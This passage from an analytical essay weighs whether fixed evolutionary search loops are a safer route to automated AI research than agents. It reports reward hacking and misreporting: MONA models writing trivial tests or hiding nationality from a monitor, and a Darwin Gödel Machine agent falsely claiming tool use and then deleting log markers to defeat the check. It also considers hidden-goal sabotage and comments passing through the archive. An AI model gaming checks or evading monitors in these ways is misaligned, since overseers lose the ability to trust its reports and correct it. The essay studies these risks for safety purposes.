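| **The surrounding code has no goals** | True of the code, but selection still favours whatever raises the score |
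| **The loop can replace agents** | Mixed evidence on tasks that a program can score, and none on other tasks |

### Services and supervised processes

Before today's language models, Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that research could be automated without one powerful agent. AI research already consists of many separate tasks, such as designing networks, tuning their settings and testing the results. If software can do each task, advances in AI can speed up further AI research without any single system planning the whole process. Drexler argued against the common picture of an AI system that keeps rewriting itself until it far surpasses people.

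Drexler calls these pieces of software "services". A customer who wants a translation or a spacecraft design needs a service that does the job well, and gains little from an agent with plans of its own. He expects optimisation to make services more narrowly focused on their tasks, with no time spent on unrelated goals such as world domination.

AlphaEvolve fits this picture quite well, since a model suggests changes, a program tests them and people decide what to use. But Drexler defines a service by the limits on its task, not by the length of a model call. An agent that spends a day on one kernel could also be a service if people limit its task and resources. His argument therefore supports giving agents bounded jobs at least as much as replacing them with short calls. He also concedes that no clear line separates safe services from dangerous agents, and that services working together could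 start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

*The spectrum* (2022), by Ought, a research organisation that studied how AI could support reasoning, makes a related case for supervising a system's process instead of its outcomes. Supervising outcomes means keeping whatever scores well, whether or not anyone understands why. By contrast, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, not because they had watched many similar telescopes unfold.

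Ought gives two reasons to prefer supervising the process. First, for some tasks, such as predicting the effects of a policy over 30 years, the outcomes arrive too late to train on. Second, a system optimised for a measured outcome has an incentive to game the measurement, and a very capable system might do so by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions.

Only part of this supports the fixed loop. People understand the role of each part of AlphaEvolve, as Ought recommends, but the loop selects programs by their scores. This is much like neural architecture search, which selects network designs by their error on data held back from training, and which Ought classes as supervising outcomes.

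### What outcome training has taught models

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested how the horizon of training affects reward hacking. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, compared ordinary reinforcement learning with "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Leaving out any discount on later rewards, each method trains a model to choose the action at step t with the highest expected value of:

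- **Ordinary training:** rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + rₜ₊₂ + …
- **MONA:** rₜ + approvalₜ

Here rₜ is the reward for the current step, and approvalₜ is an overseer's estimate of how useful that step will be later. Ordinary training can reinforce an action because it makes later rewards easier to get, whereas MONA reinforces an action only if it earns a reward immediately or the overseer expects it to help.

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A model judge checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, which poor code could pass. Its reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, better tests. MONA used the same per-step rewards as ordinary training. With it, the model earned a lower reward but wrote better code.

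In another experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it based on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged the text. With MONA, changing the nationality had little effect on the decisions.

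The third experiment used a simple grid world with no language model. An agent had to push one block into a hole while a camera watched. An agent trained over a long enough horizon obstructed the camera with one block so that it could score twice, but a fully myopic agent didn't.

These experiments are good evidence that training on later outcomes can teach a model to use one step to set up the next. They don't show that the model keeps pursuing anything after the task ends, and the safety argument depends on that. The language-model tasks had only two steps, and the researchers had prompted the model to program badly to leave room for improvement. A stronger test would check whether a model trained on long tasks pursues the same outcome in unrelated work, even when this makes the work worse.

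Farquhar and colleagues also point out that myopic training removes only one source of such behaviour. A model might still plan ahead because of something it learned in another part of its training. MONA also does not prevent exploits that take a single step, such as code that recognises the test cases and returns stored answers.

In another experiment, they based the approval on what a frozen copy of the model did next, and the model learned to steer the copy's decision through the tone of its summary. MONA's protection depends on an overseer judging whether a step makes sense without seeing how it turns out. An evolutionary loop instead judges programs by their results, so it keeps a strange program if it scores well. This lets the loop find good ideas that no overseer would have approved in advance, but it gives up MONA's protection.

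### The model behind a short call

The claim that short proposals are enough is well supported. Gupta and colleagues ran their loops on models with as few as 3 billion parameters, and each call only had to return a modified program. FunSearch made mathematical discoveries with small models specialised for writing code.

But AlphaEvolve did worse when its developers limited it to a small model, so laboratories have a reason to use the strongest model available, which is often one that also works as an agent. When Farahbakhsh and colleagues compared five systems on the kernel exercise, they used Claude Opus 5 in all of them. The model that answered OpenEvolve's short calls therefore had the same training as the one that ran AgentDiscover's sessions. If training on long tasks had given it a hidden goal, asking it for one edit at a time wouldn't have removed that goal.

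Short calls make sabotage harder because they give the model fewer chances to act, but they don't make the model trustworthy. Suppose a model with a hidden goal tries to plant a flaw in a kernel that trains other models. As an agent, it could test whether the flaw escapes the checks and revise it until it does. In a fixed loop, it gets one attempt per call and remembers nothing afterwards. It could still recognise the job from the prompt, and a comment in its code might reach later calls through the archive.

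The safety argument works as stated only if a laboratory has a model that never trained on long tasks and still writes good candidate programs. FunSearch came closer to this than AlphaEvolve does. Researchers could train two versions of a model, one with long tasks and one without, and run both in the same loop to measure how much worse the second version's candidates are.

### Training the model during the search

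Drexler notes that developers can separate learning from doing by training a system, freezing it and releasing it as a stable product. AlphaEvolve keeps this separation because its models' parameters don't change during a run, but some newer systems update theirs as they run.

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja et al., 2026) describes TTT-Discover, which trains a model on the problem it is trying to solve. In each of 50 rounds, the model makes 512 attempts, split into eight groups of 64. All the attempts in a group start from the same stored program. An evaluator scores the attempts, and training then makes attempts like the best ones more likely. A run costs about $500. On Erdős's problem about overlapping sets, TTT-Discover lowered the bound from AlphaEvolve's 0.380924 to 0.380876. It also wrote a kernel that ran about twice as fast as the best human-written one on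 one type of chip.

Ordinary training aims for a high average score, but a discovery needs only one excellent attempt. TTT-Discover therefore gives an attempt with score R the weight

e^(βR) / (average of e^(βR) over the group),

where a larger β puts more emphasis on the best attempts. Suppose a group has four attempts with scores of 1, 1, 1 and 2, and β is 2. The best attempt gets a weight of about 2.8 and the others about 0.4 each. Training makes attempts with weights above 1 more likely and those with weights below 1 less likely, apart from a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

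The reward covers only one attempt, which is roughly 16,000 tokens of reasoning and code. Suppose an attempt slows a kernel from 2,000 to 2,100 microseconds but makes possible a later version that takes 1,500. If the rest of its group did better, training would discourage the slow attempt, whatever happened later. But the archive rates a stored program by the best result that came from it, so the search would return to the slow program more often once it had led to the fast one. The search therefore favors programs with long-term value without directly training the model to pursue it.

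*ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes a closely related system that also trains one model as it searches. Its archive holds 10,000 programs, and it can show the model only the parent program, which keeps each prompt short.

TTT-Discover therefore keeps the short training horizon that the safety argument relies on. But its reward is a measured outcome, so training can strengthen any exploit that fits into one attempt, as happened when Kevin's small model learned to copy the reference code. Reassuringly, the laboratory needs only the best program, so it can delete the trained model afterwards, along with any bad behavior the model learned.

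### Long-term effects without a planner

A fixed loop's code doesn't plan or form intentions, so it has no goals in the ordinary sense. But selection can still assemble a strategy that no single model call contained. In the load-balancing exploit described earlier, one program printed hidden inputs and a later program used them. An agent ran that search, but a fixed loop that copied printed output into its prompts could produce the same two steps by accident.

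How far ahead such strategies reach depends on how long the evaluator measures each program's performance. If it runs each kernel for ten seconds in a closed container, a program gains nothing by influencing events next month. If it scored trading programs by a year of real profits, selection would favour anything that raised profits over that year, even if the model that wrote the programs had made only short edits. That could include misleading the people who might switch the program off. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but Drexler also singles out systems that pursue open-ended goals, such as making money, as a particularly difficult problem.

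Some searches also score a candidate by its descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evolves coding agents and guides the search by how productive an agent's whole family line is. This favours agents that are good at producing better agents, even if their own scores are ordinary.

### When the evolved program is an agent

Evolutionary search can produce the kind of system that proponents of the safety argument hope to avoid. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that keeps an archive of coding agents. The loop picks a parent, favouring agents with high scores and few children. The parent reads logs of its failures, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it. Fixed code then tests the new agent on programming tasks. The language model inside the agents stays frozen, and the agents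 can't change the archive or the rule for choosing parents.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of real software problems, up from 20% for the original agent. The search did worse when the original agent made all the changes, and also when each agent could build only on the latest version. The archive accepts only agents that can still edit code, so the loop selects partly for agents that can keep modifying themselves. Zhang and colleagues chose that rule to keep the search going, but it shows how a loop with no goals can favour a trait that might worry people.

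The system also gamed one of its tests. The agents sometimes claimed to have used a tool, such as a test runner, when they hadn't. The researchers tried to reduce these false claims with a score that relied on markers in the agents' logs. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, so the check no longer detected the false claims, even though the researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agents. This didn't require a goal that lasted beyond the task, since removing the markers was enough to raise the score.

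*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes to an agent from changes to the program it is working on, and puts AlphaEvolve's search in the second group. It sorts changes to an agent by depth, from its notes and tools, through the structure of its code, to the parameters of its model. A deeper change can affect more of the agent's later decisions and is harder to trace or undo. A faster kernel can still be a bad one, but unlike an evolved agent, it doesn't choose what to do next.

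*Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues at Huawei, October 2026) also gave one agent control of the search: how the system chooses parents, which programs it keeps and what instructions it gives to the models that write candidates. The agent couldn't change the official evaluator or the limit of 100 candidates. Across 21 tasks, it first revised the search method after a median of four candidates and made a median of 11 revisions per run.

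On one task, the agent wrote its survival rule backwards, so the system kept the five weakest programs. The agent later noticed and fixed the mistake, and the final winner descended from a program that the faulty rule had discarded. Letting an agent rewrite the loop can introduce errors that a fixed loop wouldn't have, but the agent may be able to correct them.

The models that wrote Organon's candidates could edit code but not run it, so their job was much like that of the model in AlphaEvolve. However, the agent directing them stayed in charge for the whole search. People therefore can't tell from short calls alone whether a long-running agent is making them.

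One compromise is to let an agent propose changes to itself but have fixed code decide whether to accept them. Ganesan did this in the Infinity Machine. The fixed code rejects a change if the new version does clearly worse on either of two sets of tasks, or costs more than 1.5 times as much. If a score jumps suspiciously far, a person has to review the change. The system tried only once to adopt a playbook it had written for itself, and the fixed code rejected the playbook because of its cost. One rejection doesn't show how well the checks would catch a harmful change.

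### Whether the loop can replace agents

Laboratories would have little reason to rely on short calls, even completely safe ones, if agents did much better work. On tasks that a program can score, agents that could run their own experiments often beat fixed loops, though not always. For example, Organon averaged 2,479 points on ten programming contest problems, compared with 2,056 for EvoX, the best of three rival systems. All four systems used the same DeepSeek model and could produce up to 100 candidates per problem.

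In their comparison, Ahmed and colleagues matched the number of candidates but not total model use, and they ran Organon once per task. Organon also did worse than EvoX and ShinkaEvolve on two geometry problems. Ahmed and colleagues say they can't tell from their records how much any one revision helped.

The claim fails for questions with no automatic score, such as which protein a drug should target, regardless of how these comparisons turn out. A laboratory could rely less on agents by using fixed loops for work that can be scored automatically, but it would still need agents or people for much of its research.

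### Faster AI development is a separate risk

The safety argument for replacing agents with fixed loops is about the danger that a model has hidden goals. Fixed loops do nothing to prevent another danger, which is that AI develops faster than people can test it, pass laws about it or adapt to it. Drexler argued that AI research could speed itself up without a unified agent, and he saw "no obvious limits" to the pace. He thought people could still guide the process, because checking what a new system does needn't slow the basic research behind it.

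Fixed loops may even speed up the wrong kind of work. Ought worried that AI would improve fastest at tasks with quick, measurable results and more slowly at forecasting, policy and research on AI safety. An evolutionary loop has the same bias because it needs a score. Measuring a kernel's speed takes seconds, but a program can't easily score whether a new oversight method will work on a more capable model. A loop could help with safety work that does have usable scores, such as how many planted bugs a monitor finds.

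AlphaEvolve has already cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The gain is small, but some agents run on Gemini, including all those in Co-Scientist. A loop built from short model calls can therefore speed up the training of the models that agents run on.
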